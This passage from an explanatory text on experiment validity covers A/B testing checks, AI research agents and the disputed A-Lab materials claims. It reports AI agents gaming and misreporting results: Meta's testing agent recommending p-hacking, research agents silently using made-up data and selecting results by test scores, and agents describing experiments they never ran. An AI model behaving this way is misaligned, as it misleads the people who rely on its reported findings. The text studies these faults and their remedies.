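The ratio check detects a broken experiment but does not repair it. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend that platforms hide all results when the p-value for the split is very low, for example below 0.001, and Microsoft does this at 0.0005. Kohavi advises teams to stop the test and look for the cause. He used a question from TestDome, a website that tests job applicants, to show how easily people miss the problem. The groups in the question are too uneven for chance to explain, so the experiment is invalid, but TestDome's official answer is to let it continue, and 49% of Kohavi's audience agreed.

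Investigators look for a pattern in the missing users. If the mismatch occurs only in one browser, the new version may fail to load there. If it appears only after analysts select a subset of users, the selection probably caused it. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends repeating the check at each step between assigning users and showing them the change, which narrows down where users went missing.

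Sometimes analysts can correct the problem using the stored logs, by excluding a bot they have identified, using a wider selection of users, or comparing the Friday and Saturday visitors separately. If the logs never recorded the missing users, nobody can know what they did, but analysts can still calculate bounds, as with the tasks missing from METR's study. In the table above, if none of the 6,106 missing users bought anything, the new version reduced purchases by 5%, and if all of them did, it increased purchases by 9%. *Frequently Asked Questions* says that bounds like these are often too wide to help.

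The usual remedy is to fix the cause and rerun the experiment. For most websites, this takes a few weeks and some staff time, and new visitors keep arriving anyway. The platform should also reassign visitors to new groups, because people who saw the broken version may behave differently the second time. It can do this by changing the experiment's name in the hash function.

Saving time by using fewer users is risky. In an example Kohavi posed to his audience, a result with a p-value of 0.005 is tested again with half as many users. If the true effect is as large as the first estimate, the repeat has only a 51% chance of reaching significance. The original estimate was 2.81 standard errors from zero. Halving the users divides that distance by √2, so the repeat's expected distance is 1.98 standard errors, just above the 1.96 needed for significance.

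### Comparing a page with itself

In an A/A test, both groups see the same version. About 5% of such tests should be significant at the 5% threshold, and their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Companies use A/A tests to check the platform itself, including how it splits users, logs data and calculates statistics.

A/A tests, which compare groups given the same treatment, don't always need new visitors. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* suggests repeatedly splitting stored data at random. If 150 of 1,000 such splits are significant at the 5% level, instead of about 50, the platform's standard errors are probably too small. This can happen when the platform assigns people at random but the analysis treats each page view as independent, which is the same mistake as treating pupils in the same school as independent in the Lanarkshire milk experiment.

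Too many p-values near 0.32 are a sign of a different problem, a single enormous value. If one customer spends M and everyone else spends almost nothing, that customer raises the average of their group of n people by about M/n. The standard error also becomes about M/n, so the difference is about one standard error whichever group the customer lands in, which gives a p-value of about 0.32.

These mistakes are easy to make. According to Dmitriev (2016), Microsoft took about two years to correctly implement CUPED, a method that uses pre-experiment data to make the estimate more precise.

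### Watching the results arrive

Platforms can show results while an experiment is running, which tempts people to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. An ordinary p-value assumes only one look at the data. If the new version has no effect, someone who checks ten times at equal intervals has about a 19% chance of seeing a significant result at least once.

The simplest solution is to fix the length of the test in advance. Sequential tests instead stay valid however often people look. They work on the same principle as the e-values in POPPER, and the ratio check is an easy example. Start with a score of 1 and multiply it after every new user:

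- by 2q if the user is in the treatment group
- by 2(1 − q) if the user is in the control group

Here q is the treatment group's share of users if something is wrong, say 0.498, which makes the two multipliers 0.996 and 1.004. In a fair split the multipliers average 1, so the score has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever reaching 2,000. A platform can raise an alarm at 2,000 and keep its false alarm rate to at most 0.05%, even if it checks after every user.

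With the book's counts, the score ends at about 83,000. If the imbalance was steady from the start, the score would have passed 2,000 after about 1.1 million users, with a third of the users still to come. Nobody knows q in advance, so the platform can average the scores for many values of q. The guarantee still holds, but the alarm may come later. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies sequential testing to this check. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes eBay's checks and notes that finding a mismatch early saves time and resources.

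Sequential tests can also measure the effect of the new version. Their confidence intervals are wider than ordinary ones at any given moment, because they have to be valid no matter when someone stops the experiment.

### Meta's testing agent

Meta has added an AI agent to its A/B testing platform. Employees can ask it for results in ordinary language or schedule it to send a report every morning. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that the language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, while fixed code computes every number. If a section of a report is empty, or a table doesn't come from one of the approved tools, the system rejects the report and the model has to correct it.

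The agent has 97 "skills", which are written instructions for combining tools. Of these, 52 establish or restore trust in a result, for example by checking the assignment, the data or the statistics. Users mostly want something simpler, and 45% of their requests are for results and analysis. But the agent can also investigate faults. In one case, it found in ten minutes that a metric was being counted twice on days when the versions of an experiment changed over. Daley and colleagues say this investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

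The fixed code prevents the model from inventing numbers in its reports, but not from choosing convenient ones. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as leaving out days with unfavourable results. One user asked whether the treatment was significant in any seven-day period. Another asked for a valid reason to remove a date whose removal would make the result significant. Such requests sometimes succeeded, as they did in the research on AI data analysts.

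If a change does nothing and each week of a four-week test is checked at the 5% level, the chance that at least one week is significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Sliding the seven-day window forward one day at a time raises that chance further. These false positives can occur even when every number is correct.

Removing a day of data is sometimes right, for instance if the logging failed, so Meta can't simply forbid it. It now audits completed agent sessions for requests and proposals to search through metrics or periods for significance, exclude data after seeing the results, or extend a running test because of its results. People may look at anything while debugging, but launch decisions should rest on the metrics, criteria and duration chosen before the test. Agents are easier to audit in this respect because their sessions leave a record, while an analyst trying different dates in a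 spreadsheet may not leave one. Daley and colleagues don't say how common the problem was or how much of it the audits catch.

### What the platform cannot check

An experiment can pass all these checks and still mislead the company about what to do, because the metric may be wrong. *Trustworthy online experiments* (2024), a blogger's summary of the book, describes a bug that made the results worse on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Searches and revenue both went up, because people had to search more and clicked on more adverts. Kohavi and Longbotham prefer to count how often people come back.

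Amazon had a similar problem when it judged marketing emails by the purchases they led to, because that metric favoured sending more emails. Once the company subtracted a few dollars for every person who unsubscribed, more than half of its campaigns turned out to be harmful. The platform could calculate both metrics correctly, but someone had to realise that losing subscribers mattered.

Users may also affect one another. Suppose a holiday site has 100 rooms and normally fills them all, 50 with guests from each group. A new feature helps the treatment group book faster, so its members take 60 rooms and leave 40 for the control group. The test shows a 50% advantage, but giving everyone the feature would add no bookings, because there are still only 100 rooms. A test can also miss a real harm when both groups share a computer. If the new version crashes it, both groups suffer, and the test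 may show no difference.

One solution is to assign whole cities instead of individuals, so that people in different groups rarely compete for the same rooms. This makes the estimate less precise, as it did when each Lanarkshire school got one kind of milk. The company also has to suspect the problem first, since the groups can be equal in size even when the problem is present.

Finally, an effect measured over two weeks may differ from the long-term effect. People may click on a new feature out of curiosity, or need a month to learn how to use it. A company can measure the long-term effect by launching the feature for 90% of users and withholding it from the other 10% for longer. This is about as precise as an even split with 36% as many users, by the formula used for patients and controls in two laboratories. Over a longer period, more people delete their cookies or switch devices. Some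 of them then see both versions, which makes the effect look smaller than it is.

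## AI research agents that design their own machine-learning experiments

Some AI agents now choose what to test and how to judge it, decisions that people make on an A/B testing platform. A user gives such an agent a machine-learning question, and it proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. Unlike AI data analysts, which work on data that someone else collected, these agents produce their own results by training and testing models.

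In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, an early system of this kind. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that several AI-generated papers have since passed peer review at machine-learning conferences and workshops, with varying amounts of human help.

### One run, from question to paper

Suppose a user asks whether normalising the inputs, which means putting them all on a similar scale, makes an image classifier more accurate. A run might go like this:

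1. The agent searches the literature and states a hypothesis, for example that normalisation raises accuracy by a few points.
2. It chooses a dataset and a baseline, which is the existing method it will try to beat. Almost any new method looks good next to a badly tuned baseline.
3. It splits the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, the agent compares versions on the validation set, and the test set should stay unused until the end.
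4. It picks a metric, such as the share of images classified correctly.
5. It decides how many times to repeat each training run. Training involves random numbers, so the same program can give slightly different results each time.
6. It chooses controls. If the new program also trains for longer, the agent needs a version that trains for longer without normalisation.
7. It runs the code, looks at the results, and often changes the plan and tries again.
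8. It selects the results to report and writes the paper.

Steps 2 to 6 are design decisions. Step 7 lets the agent change them after seeing results, many times a day.

### Three ways to score 90%

Data leakage occurs when information about the test set gets into the training or selection of a model. Suppose a faulty program copies some of the test images into the training set, and the model memorises them and gets every one right:

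reported accuracy = share leaked × 100% + share not leaked × accuracy on new images

| Test images also in the training set | Accuracy on new images | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% |

If the images show only cats and dogs in equal numbers, the model in the last row does no better on new images than a coin toss. A reported 90% is consistent with all three rows, and a larger test set made by the same program would only make that figure more precise. A reader needs either the code that split the data or new images to tell the rows apart.

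Leakage can also happen without copying. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the one that does best on 1,000 test images. If the versions make independent errors, the reported version will score about 82.4% on average, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell that the agent tried 19 others.

### Four faults under controlled conditions

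Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, on a task they invented so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. The agents had to build a classifier for sequences of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule marked "accept" or "reject".

To test how the agents choose benchmarks, the researchers gave them 20 datasets spanning five levels of difficulty, in random order and under meaningless names, and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. This did no harm because the order was random, but real lists are rarely in random order. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly over the five levels when given only the names. When the list also included the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from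 18% to 47%.

To detect leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest a leak. This check can miss a leak if the model is weak. With 20% of the labels flipped, if half the test set had leaked and the model got 55% of the rest right, it would score 77.5%, which is below the 80% limit.

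Luo and colleagues found no training on test data in 20 runs each of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. But in five runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and four of those runs scored between 97% and 100%. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose the change of data. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

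To test how the agents choose a metric, the researchers gave them two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure looked worse, which would reveal whether an agent favoured the measure with the better result. Agent Laboratory's choice followed the order of the instructions instead. When the shape measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the colour measure was first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used measures such as training loss instead.

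The clearest fault was selective reporting. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to choose which to continue or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores and had each system choose again, with 200 trials per condition.

| Version the system chose | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
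|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on validation | 0% | 49% |

If the test scores had played no part in the choice, the two columns would differ only by chance. A careful researcher might also hesitate over a version with excellent validation scores and terrible test scores, since the gap could indicate a bug. But once test scores influence the choice, they no longer give a fair estimate of how well the chosen version works.

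These systems ran on models that are now old, and newer models may choose benchmarks and metrics more sensibly. A better model would not necessarily fix the selective reporting, because the software shows the test scores to the model that chooses which results to report. Developers could fix this by hiding the scores from that model.

### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check finished projects for the four faults. For each fault, they used 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

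| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct from the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% |

The paper alone was almost useless for finding faults. With the logs and code, the model found 78% of the faults, but it also raised a false alarm in 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, more than three-quarters of the model's warnings would be wrong. The researchers had to plant some of the faults by hand, including data leakage, and naturally occurring faults may be harder or easier to find.

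### From missing controls to using them

In May 2025 agents were poor at designing experiments. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 461 tasks built from 51 published machine-learning papers. Agents running on models such as o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 were given the research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. The best average score for design was about 21%, and no agent produced a fully correct experiment with working code in more than 0.5% of the tasks checked.

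*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also withheld the method. The agents, which ran on GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, had to rediscover the findings of 30 published studies of language models. The score combined the share of an agent's claims that were correct with the share of the published findings it recovered. The best agent averaged 46.7 out of 100.

The agents did well when the question more or less implied the experiment. In one task, they had to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. An agent can do this by moving the information around and measuring accuracy at each position. The best score on this task was 91.7.

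The agents did badly when they had to construct a control. In a study of racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers removed every indication of race from patients' notes, then added a single label such as "Black" or "white" to otherwise identical notes. The agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained clues to the patient's race. A model could infer race from those clues regardless of the label, so changing the label would not isolate the effect of race. None of the four agents averaged above 34.2, and two scored zero every time.

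By October 2026, some agents had used controls well. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 research problems. Only three of the problems were in computer science, but the agents did all their experiments on computers, mostly with simulators.

GPT-6 Astra was studying a simulator that predicts how the brain responds to sound. The agent made two 40-second recordings that were identical for the first 25 seconds. If the simulator used only the sound played so far, its predictions for the two recordings would match for those 25 seconds. They differed in the first 10 seconds, so later sounds were affecting earlier predictions.

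Claude Fable 5.1 found a confounder in its own work. It had concluded that a simulated brain responded less to a text on second reading, but then ran another experiment in which the second reading produced a stronger response than the first. It decided that the earlier drop probably came from when the reading occurred in the recording, and noted that future comparisons should measure responses at the same times in the recording.

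Experts who reviewed the logs also found missed opportunities. In a fusion problem, Fable 5.1 suspected that a simulator setting was distorting the results but did not change it to find out. Geng and colleagues give examples of good and bad practice but do not say how common each was.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 47.4% on predicting new measurements, close to the 48.8% scored by the human scientists' solutions. On questions about what their explanations revealed, Fable 5.1 scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Astra 29.4%, compared with 69.7% for the humans. That comparison favours the humans, because the questions drew partly on what human scientists had already found, and the agents had only four hours per problem. The three benchmarks use different tasks and scores, so their results can't be compared to measure how much agents improved between 2025 and 2026.

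### Papers on open questions

Agents still struggle to produce a complete and trustworthy paper. In "Into the Unknown", a test by Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories, nine agents wrote 135 papers. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, 114 of the papers had integrity defects, and none met all the criteria set by scientists. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), a machine-written summary of another news report, adds that GPT-6 Astra did best and that several agents described experiments they had not run.

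Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University asked the researchers who wrote two new conference papers to judge an AI system's attempts at the same questions. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from Nature Portfolio, reports that the system ran hundreds of experiments without cheating, but its attempts scored only 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. *智能的边界* (科技小蘑菇, 2026) adds that the judges found the experimental design strange and hard to understand.

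A larger project had better results. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes how agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing each other's work. They kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their studies before publishing them. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) calls the research rigorous but says the agents still needed human guidance.

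The record of output files may explain some of the difference from "Into the Unknown", since an agent can't easily link a number to an experiment it never ran. But the projects also differed in their questions, agents and standards.

### Checks that most systems leave out

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what outsiders could check about 24 AI research systems. Twenty systems had released code, and 16 had disclosed how results were selected. Only nine had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. One person classified most of the systems. A second person, working only from abstracts, agreed with the first on whether selection was disclosed for six of ten systems, so the count of 16 is approximate.

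The survey also reports that systems usually omit a power analysis, preregistration of the main comparison (recording it before any results exist) and disclosure of every test they tried. It found almost no independent checks for confounding. It doesn't give percentages for these omissions.

Suppose accuracy varies between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If an agent runs the old and new programs once each, a useless change has a 24% chance of appearing to raise accuracy by at least 1 point. A short power analysis, using the same calculation as for the study of sex ratios, shows that the agent needs about 16 runs of each program to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point.

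### When a new experiment takes an afternoon

An agent with a badly designed computer experiment can often just run a better one. If each of those 32 runs takes an hour, one machine can finish them in a day and a half. Most FIRE-Bench runs took less than an hour, and a EurekaBench run with either Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra cost about $24. By contrast, researchers waited almost nine years for the hormone trial's answer about heart disease, so they had good reason to get as much as they could from the nurses' old questionnaires.

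This doesn't apply to all machine-learning research. Wang and colleagues chose studies that could run within 24 hours on modest hardware, and retraining a very large model is still expensive.

Being able to run many experiments also doesn't help if the agent repeats the same design. Suppose the old image classifier scores 80% and the new one, which normalises its inputs and trains for longer, scores 83%. Running both programs a hundred times would measure the 3-point gain more precisely, but would not show which change caused it. *ProbeAudit* (2026) makes the same point about a model that improves after normalisation. The agent needs what Fa and Culjak call a discriminating experiment, which here could be normalising the inputs while keeping the original training time. If normalisation alone caused the gain, accuracy would be about 83%, and if longer training alone caused it, about 80%. This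 experiment would take about as much compute as one more repeat of the old one.

Faster experimentation can also spread errors. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that an AI scientist could test thousands of hypotheses before failed replications or retractions flagged its errors. If it tested 1,000 false hypotheses at the 5% threshold and reported only the significant results, it would produce about 50 papers with false findings. The paper does not show that this has already happened.

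### Hidden test sets, reviewers and fixed plans

One remedy is to keep the final test data where the agent cannot reach them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that coding agents broke the rules about data in a machine-learning task, but none of them saw the hidden test set, so their violations did not contaminate it. This works only if the agent cannot submit many versions and keep the highest scorer. Hiding the data also does not make up for a missing control. Even if both image classifiers' scores were unbiased, the cause of the 3-point difference would still be unknown.

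A separate reviewing agent can look for problems that a hidden test set would miss, but it tends to raise false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested this kind of review on scientific code. Rewording the reviewer's task cut the share of correct code it flagged from about 69% to 36%, but also cut the share of defective code it caught from about 88% to 73%. The benchmark had errors, so some of the code labelled defective may have been correct. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) used a deliberately oversensitive leak detector, which produced 348 warnings across seven tasks. People who read the warnings found no real leaks. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had invented.

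Reviewers do better when they can run experiments as well as read about them. Maier calls the agents in the 936-agent project reliable checkers when they run the code. Ding and colleagues cite research which found that repeating an agent's run with one step changed was much better at finding the step that caused a mistake than having a model read the record. A reviewer of the image classifier could rerun the experiment without the extra training time and see whether the gain disappeared.

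The third remedy is to make the agent choose its main comparison, metric, controls and number of repeats before it sees results. Separate software should enforce the plan, since Claude Code ignored some of its own decision rules in the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues. The software must also log every run, or the agent could try the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. A registered plan can still be a bad one, since the notes in the racial bias task would have contained the other clues even if the agents had registered their designs.

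Fixing the whole plan at the start would stop an agent from learning as it goes. Instead, it can explore freely, then fix a plan before testing on new data. GPT-6 Astra did this in a EurekaBench problem about how the brain represents objects. After its first model failed a test on 24 objects, the agent chose 88 new objects and wrote down their properties before recording the simulator's responses. But it used its own estimates of those properties, although the problem required average ratings from people, and fixing the estimates in advance did not make them more accurate.

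## Robotic laboratories: consistent execution, cheap repetition and a disputed discovery claim

An AI agent whose experiments run on computers can often add a missing control in an afternoon. Chemists and biologists also need powders, cells and instruments. In a self-driving laboratory, robots handle these, and software uses each result to choose the next experiment.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to two "robot scientists" that King helped build. Adam studied the functions of yeast genes. Its software held a list of competing hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities after each result. Eve, a later system, screened compounds for drug discovery and was built more for efficient searching than for testing explanations. King regards Eve as the model for today's self-driving laboratories.

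### Choosing the most informative experiment

The software proposes an experiment, the robots run it, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model and chooses again. One widely used rule for choosing is Bayesian optimal experimental design, which picks the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information:

expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

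The uncertainty of a set of hypotheses with probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one hypothesis is certain.

Suppose either gene A or gene B makes an enzyme that yeast needs to grow well, and the two are equally likely. The laboratory can remove genes and see whether the yeast grows slowly.

| Experiment | Chance of slow growth if A makes the enzyme | If B makes it | Expected gain |
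|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A, precise measurement | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Remove A, crude measurement | 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| Remove both genes | 90% | 90% | 0 |

In the first row, slow growth raises the probability of gene A from 50% to 90%, and normal growth lowers it to 10%. Either result leaves an uncertainty of about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. Removing both genes would probably slow the yeast's growth under either hypothesis, so the result would not help to choose between them.

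### A cause that is not in the model

The software calculates these gains from its own model. Suppose gene B makes the enzyme, but the robot always puts the yeast without gene A in an outer well of the plate, where liquid evaporates and any yeast grows slowly. After three slow results, the software calculates odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, in favour of gene A.

Growing ordinary yeast in an outer well would expose the mistake. But both hypotheses predict normal growth there, so the expected gain is zero and the rule never selects this experiment.

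In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) warn that automated design can work badly when the scientific model is wrong. In some simulations, choosing experimental conditions at random did better than choosing them from a theory. They add that current methods search a predefined set of manipulations, while new research often requires someone to think of one outside that set. King makes a similar point about hypotheses. A system that can vary only numerical settings is limited to discoveries that can be expressed as settings.

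Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, give a condition under which no feasible sequence of experiments can separate two mechanisms, however well the software adapts. This extends Ashby and Barton's problem from one dataset to a whole programme of experiments. If every experiment the equipment can run would produce the same records under both mechanisms, the laboratory needs different equipment to tell them apart.

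### Ninety-six wells

Randomising the layout of every plate is one protection against unknown causes. A standard plate has 96 wells in 8 rows of 12. Suppose a laboratory puts a drug in 80 wells and leaves 16 untreated as controls, using the first and last columns for the controls because it is convenient. The drug does nothing, but the 36 wells around the edge read 10 units too high.

All 16 controls are on the edge, so their average is 10 units too high. Only 20 of the 80 treated wells are on the edge, so the treated average is 2.5 units too high. The drug therefore appears to lower the reading by 7.5 units. A robot that repeats this layout perfectly will produce the same error every time.

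If software instead places the controls at random, the edge affects both groups equally on average. The typical error on one plate, ignoring other sources of noise, is

10 × √(0.375 × 0.625) × √(1/16 + 1/80) ≈ 1.3 units

where 0.375 is the share of wells on the edge. The laboratory can do better still with blocking, which here means drawing lots separately for the edge and the centre. If 6 of the 36 edge wells and 10 of the 60 inner wells are controls, both groups have the same share of edge wells.

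| Layout | Error from the edge on one plate | Average over ten plates |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in the first and last columns | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Controls placed at random | About 1.3 in either direction | About 0.4 in either direction |
| Random within the edge and within the centre | 0 | 0 |

Random layouts are tedious to fill by hand. A person with a multichannel pipette can fill a column of eight wells at once, but a random layout requires them to follow a different list of 96 positions for each plate without losing their place. A robot can read each list from a file. Blocking removes the edge error only because somebody knew about it, whereas randomising also protects against effects nobody has noticed, such as a warm corner.

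An analyst could partly repair the convenient layout by comparing the 16 controls with the 20 treated wells on the edge and discarding the other 60 treated wells. This requires a record of what was in each well. If the treated samples had filled only inner wells, this comparison would be impossible. The same problem arises when one laboratory processes all the patients and another processes all the controls.

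King argues that automation can make science faster, cheaper, more systematic and more reproducible. King wants every scientific claim to come with a machine-readable record of the hypothesis, the reasons for choosing each experiment, the observations and the analysis. With such a record, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man would not have had to work out from sequencing labels which mouse and human samples had shared a machine. Automation can also keep researchers' expectations out of the measurements. Musslick and colleagues mention animal studies in which automated data collection overturned earlier findings, including evidence that newborn chicks can learn statistical patterns.

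But a complete log of commands doesn't fully record what happened. Xu and colleagues distinguish the conditions a laboratory ordered, the conditions the sample experienced, and what the instrument measured. For example, a furnace set to 900 °C may reach only 850 °C. King also warns that automated science could "automate error", and that an analysis can be "mathematically correct while answering the wrong question".

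### Seventy-four claims about breast cancer cells

In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper and colleagues (2022) used Eve to repeat other people's experiments. Software searched 12,260 papers for statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene in breast cancer, and the researchers selected 74 of these statements to test. Two teams tested them on two widely used breast cancer cell lines, using closely related protocols. The hypotheses came from the literature and would not change with the results, so the researchers did not let Eve choose the experiments.

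Roper and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that 43 of the 74 effects were repeatable under the same conditions. For 22, they found evidence that the effect also held with a different team or under different conditions.

The other 52 claims may still be true. An effect might be too small for the test to detect, or might occur in some cancer cells but not in these two lines. The 22 successes are also limited evidence, because both teams used the same robot. King argues that laboratories should reproduce results independently, not just repeat them on the same platform.

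Repetition took little work in this study because all 74 claims were about drugs and gene activity, so Eve could test them with nearly the same procedure. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which did not use a robot scientist, set out to replicate experiments from 50 papers. The plan for just one of those papers, *Registered report*, required a particular model of lymphoma cells and two ways of measuring RNA. A robot saves much less work if every claim needs its own cells, equipment and protocol.

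### Forty-one new materials in seventeen days

The best-known dispute about a self-driving laboratory concerns A-Lab, which makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. According to Chemistry World (2024), the A-Lab team announced in *Nature* in November 2023 that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

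*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory worked. The targets were listed as theoretical in the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted compounds. For each target, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.

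Crystals reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing peaks in the scan that are used to identify the material. Software estimated how much of the product was the target. If the estimate was 50% or less, another program proposed new ingredients, using the reactions that A-Lab had already observed. This program improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had initially had zero yield. In all, A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day.

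The loop depended on reading the scans correctly, and critics soon argued that the software had misread them. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Many of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of known disordered ones. For example, magnesium and nickel atoms that share a set of positions in a crystal can be arranged at random, which makes the crystal disordered, or in a regular alternating pattern, which makes it ordered. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations can't easily represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. It can therefore list the ordered version as a new prediction even though chemists have been making the disordered version for decades.

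Ordering often adds a few small peaks to the scan or changes their heights, while the large peaks stay almost the same. Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 products that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, including two made with human help. For 24 of them, they found no evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered compound could explain the result. For 18 of the 36, the calculated pattern fitted the scan very poorly. Some products had both problems.

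Five of the claimed compounds were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. The critics thought that only three of A-Lab's products were probably the predicted compounds, and other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

An automated score of overall fit can miss this problem. The usual score adds up the squared differences between the calculated and measured patterns. Ten points that are each wrong by 10 standard errors add 1,000 to the total, and so do 1,000 points that are each wrong by 1. The ten errors could come from a missing peak that rules out the proposed structure, while the thousand could come from a harmless error in the shape of the large peaks. Leeman and colleagues argue that no value of the score is enough alone, and that an analyst must also try to fit the scan with known compounds.

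### What the stored scans could settle

Some of these disagreements could be settled from the existing scans, and others could not:

| Claimed compound | Sign of the predicted order | In A-Lab's scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | An extra peak near 21.1° | Absent |
| Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ | A peak at 18.4° that is 59% as high as the tallest, not 33% | Much lower than the ordered structure predicts |
| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | An extra peak at 9.3° | Not measured, because scans began at 10° |
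| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | Extra peaks that are extremely weak | Ordered and disordered patterns look almost identical |

For Mg₃NiO₄, there is a second check. The spacing of atoms in a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide changes almost in proportion to its composition, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's team reported 4.203:

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

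So about a quarter of the metal atoms should be nickel, as the formula requires. The robots had apparently mixed the right ingredients and produced an ordinary disordered mixture of the two oxides.

For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, no re-analysis can recover a peak outside the measured range. If the team kept the powder and the machine can scan from a lower angle, a new measurement might take only minutes.

Repeating the X-ray scan would not help with the compound of tin, antimony and lead. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the tin and antimony ions in this compound have 46 electrons each, so swapping them hardly changes the pattern. Chemists would need another kind of measurement to tell the two ions apart. For new materials in general, Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the chemical composition and suggest growing small single crystals, which give much clearer information about structure than powder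 does.

The critique also had weaknesses. Leeman and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed the scans by tracing the published graphs. They acknowledged that this lowered the quality of the data and did not claim that their fits were definitive. The missing 21.1° peak is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on a subtle fit. Their identifications of complicated mixtures are less certain.

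### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the scans better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* eventually published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They then re-analysed the original scans by hand, confirming 36 successes and calling the other four inconclusive, and reviewers assessed this re-analysis. The success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%.

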